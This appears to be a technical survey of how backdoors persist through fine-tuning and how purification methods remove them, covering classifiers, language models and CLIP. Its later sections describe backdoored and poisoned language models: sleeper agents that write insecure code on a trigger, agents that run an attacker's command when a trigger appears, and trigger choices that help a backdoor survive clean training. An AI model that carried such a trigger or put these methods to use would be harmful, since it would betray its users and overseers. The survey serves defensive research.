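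An attacker can help a backdoor survive clean fine-tuning by choosing a trigger whose gradients point in a similar direction to those of the clean task. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in small language models and then fine-tuned them on clean data for the same task, judging whether film reviews were positive. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, a plain trigger made of rare words had a gradient similarity of 0.20 with the clean task, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 70%. A trigger chosen for its similarity to the clean task reached 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%.

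The formula doesn't fully explain this result, because a similarity of 0.20 is positive, so a small step should have strengthened the plain backdoor slightly. Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last transformer layer, which can differ from gradients with respect to the weights. The formula also doesn't hold over many steps.

### Forcing the weights to move

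FT-SAM, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, changes where fine-tuning measures the gradient. They had observed that neurons involved in a backdoor often have large weights. The method solves

min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here w stands for the model's weights, ε is a temporary change to them, L is the loss on trusted data and ρ limits the size of the change. T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, which allows larger weights to change more. For each batch of images, the algorithm:

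1. calculates the change ε that raises the loss most, using a linear approximation;
2. measures the gradient at the altered weights w + ε;
3. uses that gradient to update the original weights w.

In the approximation, each weight changes in proportion to its gradient times the square of its value. A weight three times as large as another with the same gradient changes nine times as much. The altered model makes larger errors on the trusted images, so the gradients are larger, particularly for the neurons that respond to the trigger.

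On a PreAct-ResNet18, FT-SAM left an average ASR of 2.5% across the ten attacks, compared with 38.8% for plain fine-tuning, and both left clean accuracy at about 92%. Against Blended, ASR was 4.9% after FT-SAM and 82.2% after plain fine-tuning. On the ViT-B/16 with a TrojanNN backdoor, FT-SAM did no better than plain fine-tuning, so small gradients at the starting weights do not fully explain why that backdoor survived.

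Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, give another reason a method like FT-SAM could work. They argue that a backdoored model settles in a sharper minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, because it has to learn both the normal task and the trigger. They tested four backdoors and found that sharpness during training was greater with each of them than in a clean model. Moving the model to a flatter minimum should then remove the backdoor. They say that FT-SAM is slow and reduces accuracy on clean data, and their own method adds a penalty for changing weights that matter for clean data.

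The evidence for this account is mixed. Karim and colleagues prove that poisoned data raise an upper limit on sharpness, but a higher limit doesn't mean the minimum a model reaches is sharper. Wu and colleagues found that most of their backdoored CIFAR-10 models were at fairly flat points when they measured the loss on clean images. Several defenses, especially ANP, left the models at sharper points than before. Purification therefore doesn't always move a model to a flatter minimum, even if that is one way to achieve it.

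### Which layers to train

Feature shift tuning came out of a comparison of fine-tuning methods. Min and colleagues divided a ResNet-18 into a feature extractor and a final layer that turns features into class scores. They trained one or both parts on trusted data, sometimes after replacing the final layer's weights with random ones. The table shows averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 1% and 0.5% of the training set poisoned.

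| What the defender trains | Final layer at the start | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Final layer only | Original | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Whole network | Original | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Whole network | Random | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Feature extractor only | Random, then frozen | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Training only the final layer did nothing against these backdoors, although it brought ASR below 5% for the attacks that Min and colleagues tested at poisoning rates of 10% or more. They explain the difference with two-dimensional plots of the features of Blended images. At a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images formed a group separate from genuine members of the target class, so a new final layer could treat the two differently, but at 1% the two overlapped. The plots are only suggestive, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances.

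The last two rows show why large initial gradients aren't enough. A random final layer gives the correct one of ten classes a probability of around 0.1, so the first updates are large in both cases. But if the final layer can also learn, it can soon adapt to the old features, and the errors shrink before the features have changed much. Freezing the final layer forces the features to change instead. ETF-FT, which freezes a symmetrical final layer, works similarly and weakened the TrojanNN backdoor in the ViT-B/16.

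Feature shift tuning trains the whole network but keeps the final layer away from its old weights. Starting from a random final layer, it minimizes

L + α (w · w_old), with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

L is the loss on trusted data, w and w_old are the new and old weights of the final layer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because w and w_old have the same length, their dot product depends only on the angle between them. The penalty is largest when they point the same way, so training turns the final layer away from its old direction, and the feature extractor has to adapt. In later tests on a ResNet-18 with a 5% poisoning rate, this method reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for all four attacks, with a clean accuracy of about 94%.

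Training fewer weights doesn't necessarily make purification weaker. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) argues that changing one layer is enough to remove a backdoor if the optimizer accounts for the curvature of the loss. A version of the method by Karim and colleagues trains only the singular values of each weight matrix (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions), which makes it almost five times as fast. Both methods change the training procedure as well as the choice of weights, which may explain why they do better than ordinary training of the final layer.

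An adapter is also limited in what it can change. LoRA, the most common kind, leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds BA, the product of two thin matrices. This can be enough to remove a backdoor. The edit that removed a backdoor direction r from vision transformers replaced W with W − r(rᵀW), which an adapter can reproduce exactly with B = −r and A = rᵀW. For a 768 by 768 matrix, this takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. But clean training doesn't push an adapter toward this solution any more than it pushes the full network. The original weights also remain in the file, so detaching the adapter would restore the backdoor.

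In tests by Cui and colleagues, the measures that preserved a model's original skill also preserved its backdoor. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model containing their gradient-aligned backdoor on programming and mathematics, comparing several training regimes but not adapters. Updating all the weights lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 67%, but accuracy on film reviews also fell, to 81%. When they mixed in clean film reviews, accuracy recovered to 88% and ASR to 100%. Freezing some of the weights kept accuracy at 95% and ASR at 100%, but programming accuracy ended at only 10%.

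### A low attack success rate can be fragile

If purification changes a model's weights only slightly, the backdoor may be easy to restore. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this by purifying small convolutional networks with five methods, then retraining each for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which at most ten had the trigger and the attacker's label. They gave the same training to a network that had never had a backdoor, to check that so few poisoned images couldn't create one.

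For a second control, called exact purification, they fine-tuned the backdoored model on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger, which no ordinary defender could do. The table shows ASR in percent before and after the retraining test, for a ResNet-18 with 5% of its original training set poisoned. BTI is a trigger-inversion method.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
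|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |
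| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |

All five practical methods seemed to have removed the backdoors, but the attack success rate rose above 50% in every case after retraining. The same retraining barely changed the network that had never been backdoored, so the purified models must have kept something that made the backdoor quick to relearn. The retraining set contained triggered images, so the test doesn't show that a removed backdoor returns during ordinary training on clean data.

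To explain the difference, Min and colleagues examined models between the backdoored weights W₀ and the purified weights W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The mixture is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the purified model at t = 1. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) as t decreased from 1. For the practical methods, ASR rose by more than 20 percentage points before t reached 0.5 or soon after. For exact purification, ASR stayed low until t was below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. They conclude that the practical methods stop too close to the backdoored model along this path.

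Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to push the model farther away. At each step it moves the current weights W a distance ρ back toward the backdoored weights, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient to W:

min over W of L(W + ρ (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖)

The training data are correctly labeled trusted images, some with triggers that BTI reconstructed. In the setting of the table, PAM reduced average ASR to 2.2%, and the retraining test raised it only to 4.6%. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. BTI also trains on reconstructed triggers but failed the test, so PAM probably resisted retraining because of its step back toward the backdoored model. A larger ρ also made the models more resistant. It is less certain that distance itself is the cause, since the step also changes which errors the model learns from.

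PAM was less effective on Tiny ImageNet, a larger task, where average ASR after the test was 7.5% and clean accuracy fell by almost five points. For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues chose different values of ρ for different attacks, although a defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing ρ by clean accuracy instead, and found that results changed little once ρ exceeded 0.3. They didn't test transformers, so it's unknown whether purified transformers stay closer to their backdoored versions than ResNets do.

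### Does model size matter?

Large models have far more weights than they need to fit a small trusted dataset, and this spare capacity could help a backdoor survive. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalizes part of this argument. It defines memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of extra, irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of model can memorize while still classifying normal data correctly. In its setting, a backdoor attack is possible if and only if this capacity is above zero for the inputs that the attacker can create. The theorem covers whether a backdoor can exist, but not how hard it is to remove.

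Each fine-tuning update is a sum of terms, one for each trusted image and class, so 2,500 images and ten classes give 25,000 terms. As long as the weights move only a little, fine-tuning can change them in at most about 25,000 independent directions. A ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights, so the trusted data leave more than 99.9% of the possible directions untouched. The same data leave 99.8% untouched in a ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights. Both networks have ample room for a backdoor, so spare capacity alone can't explain why backdoors are easier to remove from one than from the other.

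To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to train models of different sizes on the same data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights that share a basic design. Each was trained from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The backdoor made the model issue an attacker's command when its input contained either a file path with the word "anthropic" or a string of rare characters. All later training used clean data, starting with example answers, then preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

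The table gives average ASR over three runs. An attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command.

| Trigger | Weights | ASR after example answers | ASR after all training | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 13.1% | 92% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 51.9% | 93% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 92.7% | 101% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.1% | 68% |
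| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 4.0% | 59% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.5% | 80% |

The backdoor was much stronger in larger models. But the last two stages of training removed a similar share of it at every model size when the trigger was a file path, and the share removed showed no steady trend with size when the trigger was the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. These figures could equally well mean that larger models learned the association better in the first place.

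The experiment can't show whether the first clean stage removed more of the backdoor from small models. Before that stage the models hadn't learned the conversation format, so their measured ASR was low whatever they had learned about the trigger. Results also varied between runs, with ASR after the first stage ranging from 29% to 87% for the file-path trigger at 1.7 billion weights. The clean stages were ordinary training, so they don't show how a dedicated purification method would perform.

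Cui and colleagues found the opposite relationship for some backdoors they inserted by fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning on the film reviews, the plain trigger still had an ASR of 70% in a model with 0.5 billion weights, but 0% in one with 1.5 billion. The comparison is uneven because the plain trigger's ASR in the larger model was only 46% before clean fine-tuning. An optimized trigger started at 100% in both models and ended at 91% in the smaller one and 4% in the larger.

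When the researchers edited the weights instead, the attack success rate fell from 69% to 48% in the smaller model and stayed at about 53% in the larger. The trigger was three tokens long in the smaller model and ten in the larger, so size wasn't the only difference. These results don't support a general rule that larger models keep backdoors longer.

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports a counterexample to any such rule. Its backdoored GPT-Neo model has 2.7 billion weights, about 245 times as many as a ResNet-18. Fine-tuning on a collection of books reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as before the attack. The rate was 13% after fine-tuning on other web text and 37% after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles.

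The small-gradient argument may apply less well to such a model. Ordinary text is hard to predict, so a language model rarely gives the next token a probability of 0.99, and individual examples continue to produce gradients large enough to move the weights. An image classifier that has memorized its training set no longer gets gradients of that size.

Some evidence from vision also suggests that width can help the defender. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* compared I-BAU on several CIFAR-10 networks with equally strong backdoors. In wider networks, the effect of unlearning carried over better from the trusted images to new ones. The networks also differed in architecture, so width may not have been the cause.

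### How the backdoor entered the model

The transformers in purification experiments often learned the backdoor after pretraining on clean data, while many of the ResNets learned it while being trained from scratch. This difference could make the transformers either easier or harder to purify.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* gives a reason to expect backdoors inserted after pretraining to be easier to remove. It compares the features of BadNets images in two ResNet-18 networks, one pretrained on ImageNet and one with random starting weights. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group in the pretrained network but mixed with clean images in the other. This separation should help the defender if, as Min and colleagues argue for different poisoning rates, backdoors with separate features are easier to remove. The evidence is again a two-dimensional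 plot, and the paper doesn't test whether purification works better on the pretrained network.

Pretrained transformers usually fit small datasets very well, so fine-tuning them on clean data may produce only small gradients. The ViT-B/16 with the TrojanNN backdoor was more accurate on clean images than the ResNet, and it may have made so few errors on the trusted images that fine-tuning barely changed its weights. This is conjecture, because the published results don't include the transformer's gradients or the distance its weights moved.

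A clean pretrained model with a backdoor added later is also a poor stand-in for a model whose pretraining data were poisoned. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor was present before the model learned to hold a conversation or use a command line, and it survived all the clean training that followed. The ASR that remained depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the trigger. In the largest model, it was 92.7% when the documents stated in ordinary prose that the file path calls for the command, but only 3.2% when they showed example conversations containing both.

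Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which clean conversations never contradict, while the examples teach a way of responding that clean conversations overwrite. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the gradient argument that clean data can correct only the behavior it brings out.

Backdoors inserted by fine-tuning can also last. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), cited in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), models trained to write insecure code on a trigger continued to do so after reinforcement learning for safety. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggers a language model to reveal its hidden instructions. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated news-classification task. The model's accuracy on that task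 was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% of a model that never had the backdoor.

But backdoors inserted by the same route can respond very differently to clean fine-tuning. In the 1.5-billion-weight model that Cui and colleagues tested, clean fine-tuning on the film reviews cut the ASR of the trigger optimized only to work well from 100% to 4%, but left that of the gradient-aligned trigger at 100%. Fine-tuning had inserted both backdoors, so the insertion route can't alone determine whether a backdoor survives. Experiments on different routes also differ in trigger, task, model and clean training data, so comparing them doesn't show how much the route contributes.

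## Contrastive encoders and CLIP

Researchers can isolate the effect of the training objective by training the same ResNet-18 architecture on the same images, either with labels or with a contrastive objective that doesn't need them.

### Training without labels

When a contrastive encoder learns from images alone, a matching pair usually consists of two altered copies of one image, such as two crops with different color shifts. SimCLR, a common form of this training, minimizes the following loss for each image x:

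−ln [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here f(x) is the encoder's output vector, x⁺ is the other copy of the same image, and the sum runs over copies x⁻ of other images. The dot product measures similarity, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.5 and there are two other images, each with a similarity of 0.1 to x. If the matching copy has a similarity of 0.5, the loss is 0.64. If training raises that similarity to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.34.

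The formula contains no classes, so someone who wants a classifier trains a small last layer on labeled images afterward. The encoder alone has no such layer for ETF-FT and feature shift tuning to reset, and no classes for Neural Cleanse to search. A defender can wait until someone adds a classifier, but the backdoor is already in the encoder by then, and the next user will have different classes.

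Because there are no labels to falsify, the attacker adds the trigger to some images of the target class, such as airplanes. The two copies of a poisoned image share the trigger and the features of an airplane, and the encoder learns to use both to match the copies.

### One network, two objectives

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks with supervised and with contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 100 classes of ImageNet. They poisoned 1% of the training images. Their main trigger strengthened a particular frequency in the image, and in both settings they added it only to images of the target class.

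They also set the training length so that both kinds of network reached similar clean accuracy, about 82% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. This is low for a supervised ResNet-18, so the supervised networks probably stopped training well before they had finished learning. Apart from that, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the training objective.

To measure how far the encoder mixes triggered images with real members of the target class, Li and colleagues defined an entanglement ratio:

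1. Collect 800 clean images from each class and 800 poisoned images, which count as an extra class.
2. Take 1,000 other clean images of the target class and find each one's nearest neighbors in the collection, using the encoder's vectors.
3. Calculate the average share of neighbors that come from each class.

If three of an airplane's ten nearest neighbors are poisoned images, the ratio for that airplane is 30%. Poisoned images were no more common among the neighbors than images of an unrelated class in the supervised networks, but they were much more common in the contrastive networks. With MoCo, another contrastive method, poisoned images made up about 31% of the neighbors on CIFAR-100, roughly the same share as real images of the target class.

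The poisoned images in the training set were pictures of the target class, so some overlap with clean images of that class is natural. But the supervised networks kept the two apart. The overlap also appeared in contrastive versions of ResNet-50 and two small convolutional networks, ShuffleNet and MobileNet. Li and colleagues didn't test transformers.

A second experiment supports the idea that a contrastive backdoor depends on the target class's real features. Li and colleagues varied the width of a square patch trigger and measured the attack success rate (ASR):

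| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

In supervised networks, the attack success rate rose quickly with patch size and then stayed near 100%. In the contrastive networks, a large patch made the attack fail, apparently because it dominated the poisoned images. The encoder could then match two copies of an image by the patch alone, so training did not push it to place them near airplanes.

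### Pruning an entangled backdoor

This mixing affects fine-pruning, which removes the neurons that are least active on clean images. In the supervised ResNet-18, Li and colleagues brought ASR to zero by pruning about 240 neurons from the last convolutional layer, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive networks, accuracy and ASR fell together, and the backdoor stopped working only after the researchers had pruned almost every neuron in the layer.

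Fine-pruning had produced a similar pattern in vision transformers, where accuracy usually collapsed before the backdoor stopped working. Here it appeared in a ResNet-18 after the training objective changed, so this kind of failure doesn't require a transformer. Li and colleagues describe only the pruning step, and fine-tuning afterward might have given better results.

Pruning could still work against the contrastive backdoor. CLP, which removes channels that can amplify small changes by an unusual amount, left a SimCLR network with an ASR of 14.3% and an accuracy of 80.4% when CLP's cutoff u was set to 2.4. Fine-pruning may therefore have failed because activity on clean images does not reliably show which neurons carry this backdoor.

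CLP was harder to tune on the contrastive network, where it worked for u between 2.2 and 3.0, than on the supervised one, where it worked between 1.8 and 6.5. Li and colleagues chose 2.4 by finding the point where the accuracy curve bends. This method requires some labeled test images but not the trigger, so a defender could use it in practice.

Detection also became harder under contrastive training. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for training images whose loss falls unusually fast. When it flagged 1% of the training set, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in the supervised setting and 2.4% in the contrastive one. STRIP, which checks whether a prediction survives changes to the image, did no better than chance on the contrastive network. Neural Cleanse, which treats an anomaly index above 2 as suspicious, gave the patch trigger an index of 4.57 in the supervised network and 1.09 in the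 contrastive one. It missed the frequency trigger in both networks, so that failure is little evidence about the effect of contrastive training.

Training a new classifier on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. Li and colleagues pretrained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 images, then trained only a new last layer for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones. The original target class wasn't among the new labels, but the classifier put most triggered images in a single wrong class, probably the one whose vectors were closest to theirs. A supervised encoder had nearly the same problem, with accuracy of 46.7% on clean images and 14.3% on triggered ones, so contrastive training isn't the main cause here. Both results match the finding on small classifiers that a new last layer often can't repair the features below it.

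### In CLIP, a caption can do the work of a label

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Its loss has the same form as SimCLR's, but an image's partner is its caption. For a batch of N pairs, the image half of the loss is the average of

−ln [ exp(I_j·T_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(I_j·T_k/τ) ]

where I_j and T_j are the vectors of image j and its caption, and the sum runs over all N captions. The other half compares each caption with all the images in the same way. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it requires no training on labeled examples of the classes.

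The usual backdoor attack on CLIP adds a trigger to images of all kinds and replaces their captions with ones that describe the target. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) poisoned 75 of 3 million image-caption pairs this way, with bananas as the target, and the trained model classified 95% of triggered ImageNet photographs as bananas.

This attack resembles a supervised one more than the label-free attacks described above, so the entanglement results may not carry over to CLIP. Bansal and colleagues measured the average squared distance between an image's vectors with and without a Blended trigger. The distance was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in a poisoned one, equivalent to cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.19. In a two-dimensional plot, the triggered images formed a separate group far from their clean versions. The plot doesn't show whether that group overlapped with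 images of real bananas, which the entanglement ratio would measure.

### CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues proposed CleanCLIP, the first purification method designed for CLIP. It fine-tunes both encoders on trusted image–caption pairs, using the sum of the ordinary CLIP loss and a self-supervised loss. The self-supervised loss matches each image with an altered copy and each caption with a reworded version. Because this loss trains each encoder separately, it should weaken the link between the trigger in the images and the target in the captions.

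In their main test, they trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch on 3 million image-caption pairs, 1,500 of which were poisoned. They then purified the models with 100,000 clean pairs. Each cell in the table gives ASR followed by clean accuracy on ImageNet, both in percent. In the label-consistent attack, the triggered images already had captions that mentioned bananas.

| Fine-tuning loss | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
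|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 99.9 / 19.1 | 99.5 / 18.3 | 99.2 / 18.8 | 83.6 / 19.3 |
| CLIP loss only | 99.8 / 18.5 | 99.0 / 17.8 | 98.0 / 17.9 | 70.1 / 18.4 |
| Self-supervised loss only | 0.9 / 13.1 | 0.5 / 11.1 | 0.0 / 12.8 | 0.9 / 13.4 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 18.1 | 0.1 / 18.7 | 11.1 / 19.0 |

Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone left most of these backdoors nearly as strong as before, much as clean fine-tuning did in some small classifiers. Fine-tuning with the self-supervised loss alone removed them but also made the model worse at matching images with captions. Combining the two losses removed most of the backdoor effect and preserved most of the model's matching ability.

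These models were weak, with clean accuracy below 20%. For a more realistic test, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP model, which had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to plant a BadNets backdoor. CleanCLIP lowered ASR from 94.6% to 17% and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned the poisoned image encoders from the main test as ordinary classifiers, using 50,000 labeled ImageNet photographs. This brought ASR to zero for three attacks and 0.2% for the fourth. Unlike the experiment that trained only a new last layer, this one changed the encoder. The method suits someone who has labels and needs a classifier for one set of classes. Zero-shot classification requires the image encoder to match the text encoder, and this fine-tuning doesn't train it to stay matched.

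### The effect of the pretraining objective

CleanCLIP's success depends heavily on the model's pretraining objective. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, compared models pretrained with the CLIP loss alone to models pretrained with both CLIP and self-supervised losses. Developers have used such combined losses because they tend to improve zero-shot accuracy.

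Verma and colleagues ran CleanCLIP with many learning rates and saved the model after every pass through the trusted data. They then picked the most accurate saved model with an ASR of at most 5%. The table shows the relative change in clean accuracy from the original model to this one, so a fall from 24% to 12% would count as −50%.

| Image encoder and insertion route | Attack | Plain CLIP loss | CLIP and self-supervised losses |
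|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch, 3 million pairs | BadNets | +3% | −17% |
| ResNet-50, from scratch, 6 million pairs | BadNets | +1% | −45% |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | Label-consistent | +10% | −16% |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI's model poisoned by fine-tuning | BadNets | −17% | −33% |
| Vision transformer, from scratch, 6 million pairs | BadNets | −30% | −41% |

In every row, purification reduced accuracy more when training on the poisoned data had included the self-supervised loss. In the 6-million-pair ResNet test, both models started at about 24% accuracy, but the model trained without that loss ended at 24.0% and the model trained with it ended at 13.1%. Both ResNet runs used the same architecture and the same number of poisoned pairs, so neither can explain the gap. Batch size could account for part of it, since it was 256 pairs without the self-supervised loss and 128 with it.

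Purification may fail because a model already trained with both of CleanCLIP's losses has little left to learn from them. Verma and colleagues tested this idea by adding a third loss, which trained the image encoder to sort the trusted images into 1,000 groups. This gave the model something new to learn, but purification still failed, even when a much stronger model assigned the groups. A different loss might have worked better.

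The table also gives unusually direct evidence about the effect of architecture. With the plain loss, 6 million pairs and 3,000 poisoned examples, purification reduced the transformer's accuracy by 30% but did not reduce the ResNet's. But vision transformers generally need more data than ResNets to train well from scratch, and 6 million pairs is a small dataset for CLIP, so a transformer pretrained on hundreds of millions of pairs might behave differently.

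How the backdoor was inserted also seems to matter, since the ResNet poisoned after pretraining lost 17% of its accuracy and the one poisoned from scratch lost none. However, OpenAI's model started at about 60% accuracy, and further training on a smaller, narrower dataset can harm such a model even without a backdoor. This result also fits the original CleanCLIP test on OpenAI's model, which preserved accuracy but reduced the ASR only to 17%.

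A defender can't select the best saved model as Verma and colleagues did, because that requires measuring ASR. This hardly matters with plain pretraining, where the three runs they plotted moved steadily toward high accuracy and low ASR, so a defender could take the last model. With the combined losses, the best model appeared partway through, and further training could lower accuracy and raise ASR again.

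### Stripes, triangles and watermarks

CleanCLIP's effectiveness also depends on the trigger. The usual BadNets and Blended attacks on CLIP use random noise as the patch or overlay. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) replaced the noise with simple regular patterns: one-pixel colored stripes, faint triangles, or the word "Watermarked" in red.

CleanCLIP makes its self-supervised pairs by altering images in fixed ways. Singh and colleagues suspected that these alterations include something close to random noise but nothing like stripes, so they added stripes to test this. ASR for a Blended trigger made of stripes fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, while ASR for the watermark fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. CleanCLIP can evidently teach a model to ignore a pattern when the alterations include it, but a defender doesn't know which pattern to add.

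Their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), doesn't try to imitate the trigger. It moves the model's output vectors away from those of the poisoned model while preserving the match between images and captions. For the image encoder, the distance is

D_image = average of ‖φ(x) − φ_P(x)‖²

where φ(x) is the current vector of a trusted image x and φ_P(x) is its vector in the original poisoned model. D_text is the same for captions. PAR minimizes

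L_CLIP − ½ (D_image + D_text)

but drops each distance from the formula while it is above a threshold, normally 2.15. Training therefore pushes the vectors away at first. Once they are far enough, only the CLIP loss remains, and accuracy recovers.

All vectors have length 1, so the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. An average squared distance of 2.15 means an average similarity of about −0.08, so the new vectors are typically slightly more than 90 degrees from the old ones. Any system that stores the old vectors, such as an image search index, would need to recompute them.

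The case for PAR rests on experiments, because moving the vectors far from their original positions doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. CLIP's predictions depend only on the similarities between image and caption vectors. If both encoders rotated all their vectors in the same way, the vectors could move as far as PAR requires, but every similarity would stay the same, including those that make the backdoor work.

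Singh and colleagues planted backdoors in OpenAI's CLIP models by fine-tuning them on about 400,000 image-text pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, and then purified the models with 250,000 clean pairs. Before purification, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 85% in every case except Blended noise on the transformer, where it was 51%. The table shows the ASR that remained on ImageNet after purification. BadCLIP is an attack that optimizes its patch against the model.

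| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, noise patch | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| BadNets, striped patch | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Blended, noise | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Blended, stripes | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended, triangles | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Blended, watermark | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
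| BadCLIP | 40.1% | 30.4% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

PAR left a lower attack success rate than CleanCLIP in every case. Both methods reduced clean accuracy from 57–60% to about 53–56%. But the striped patch still worked on 42% to 50% of images after PAR, so PAR did not remove that backdoor.

CleanCLIP did worse on the transformer than on the ResNet against three triggers and better against four, so the transformer wasn't consistently harder to purify. The type of trigger had a larger and more consistent effect than the architecture.

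PAR also worked on ViT-L/14, a much larger transformer, where it cut the striped patch's ASR from 100% to 0.0% and the watermark's from 99.3% to 17.0%. CleanCLIP left both above 83%. PAR reduced clean accuracy more on this model, by about eight points, compared with five for CleanCLIP. On SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different contrastive loss, PAR left an ASR of 36.6% for the striped patch and 30.9% for the watermark.

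The measured ASR can also depend on the task. On ViT-B/32, PAR reduced the triangle trigger's ASR to 15.9% in ImageNet classification. When Singh and colleagues used the same model to retrieve COCO captions, the target still appeared among the top five for 91.5% of triggered images. Retrieval is an easier goal for the attacker because even fifth place counts as a success, but a user who tested only classification would badly underestimate the remaining backdoor.

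Some of PAR's advantage over CleanCLIP comes from details of training rather than from its new loss. PAR's learning-rate schedule starts high. With CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR left an ASR of 25.4% for the Blended stripes on the ResNet instead of 0.1%, though clean accuracy was also 1.6 points higher. PAR also adds noise to some images and cuts small pieces out of others. Without the noise, ASR for the same trigger was 18.7%. The new loss still helps, since CleanCLIP left an ASR of 61.8%.

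Singh and colleagues also purified a ResNet-50 CLIP model that had never had a backdoor. Its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%, about as much as in the poisoned models, so most of the accuracy loss comes from the method itself. When they applied PAR to a model poisoned while it trained from scratch, ASR fell from 91.3% to zero. However, that model's clean accuracy was only about 6%, so the result is weak evidence of how PAR would perform on a well-trained model with poisoned pretraining data.

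### Purifying CLIP with synthetic pairs

A defender may not have 250,000 trusted pairs. Singh and colleagues therefore tried PAR with SynthCLIP, a dataset of captions and matching pictures from an image generator. The results for ViT-B/32 were:

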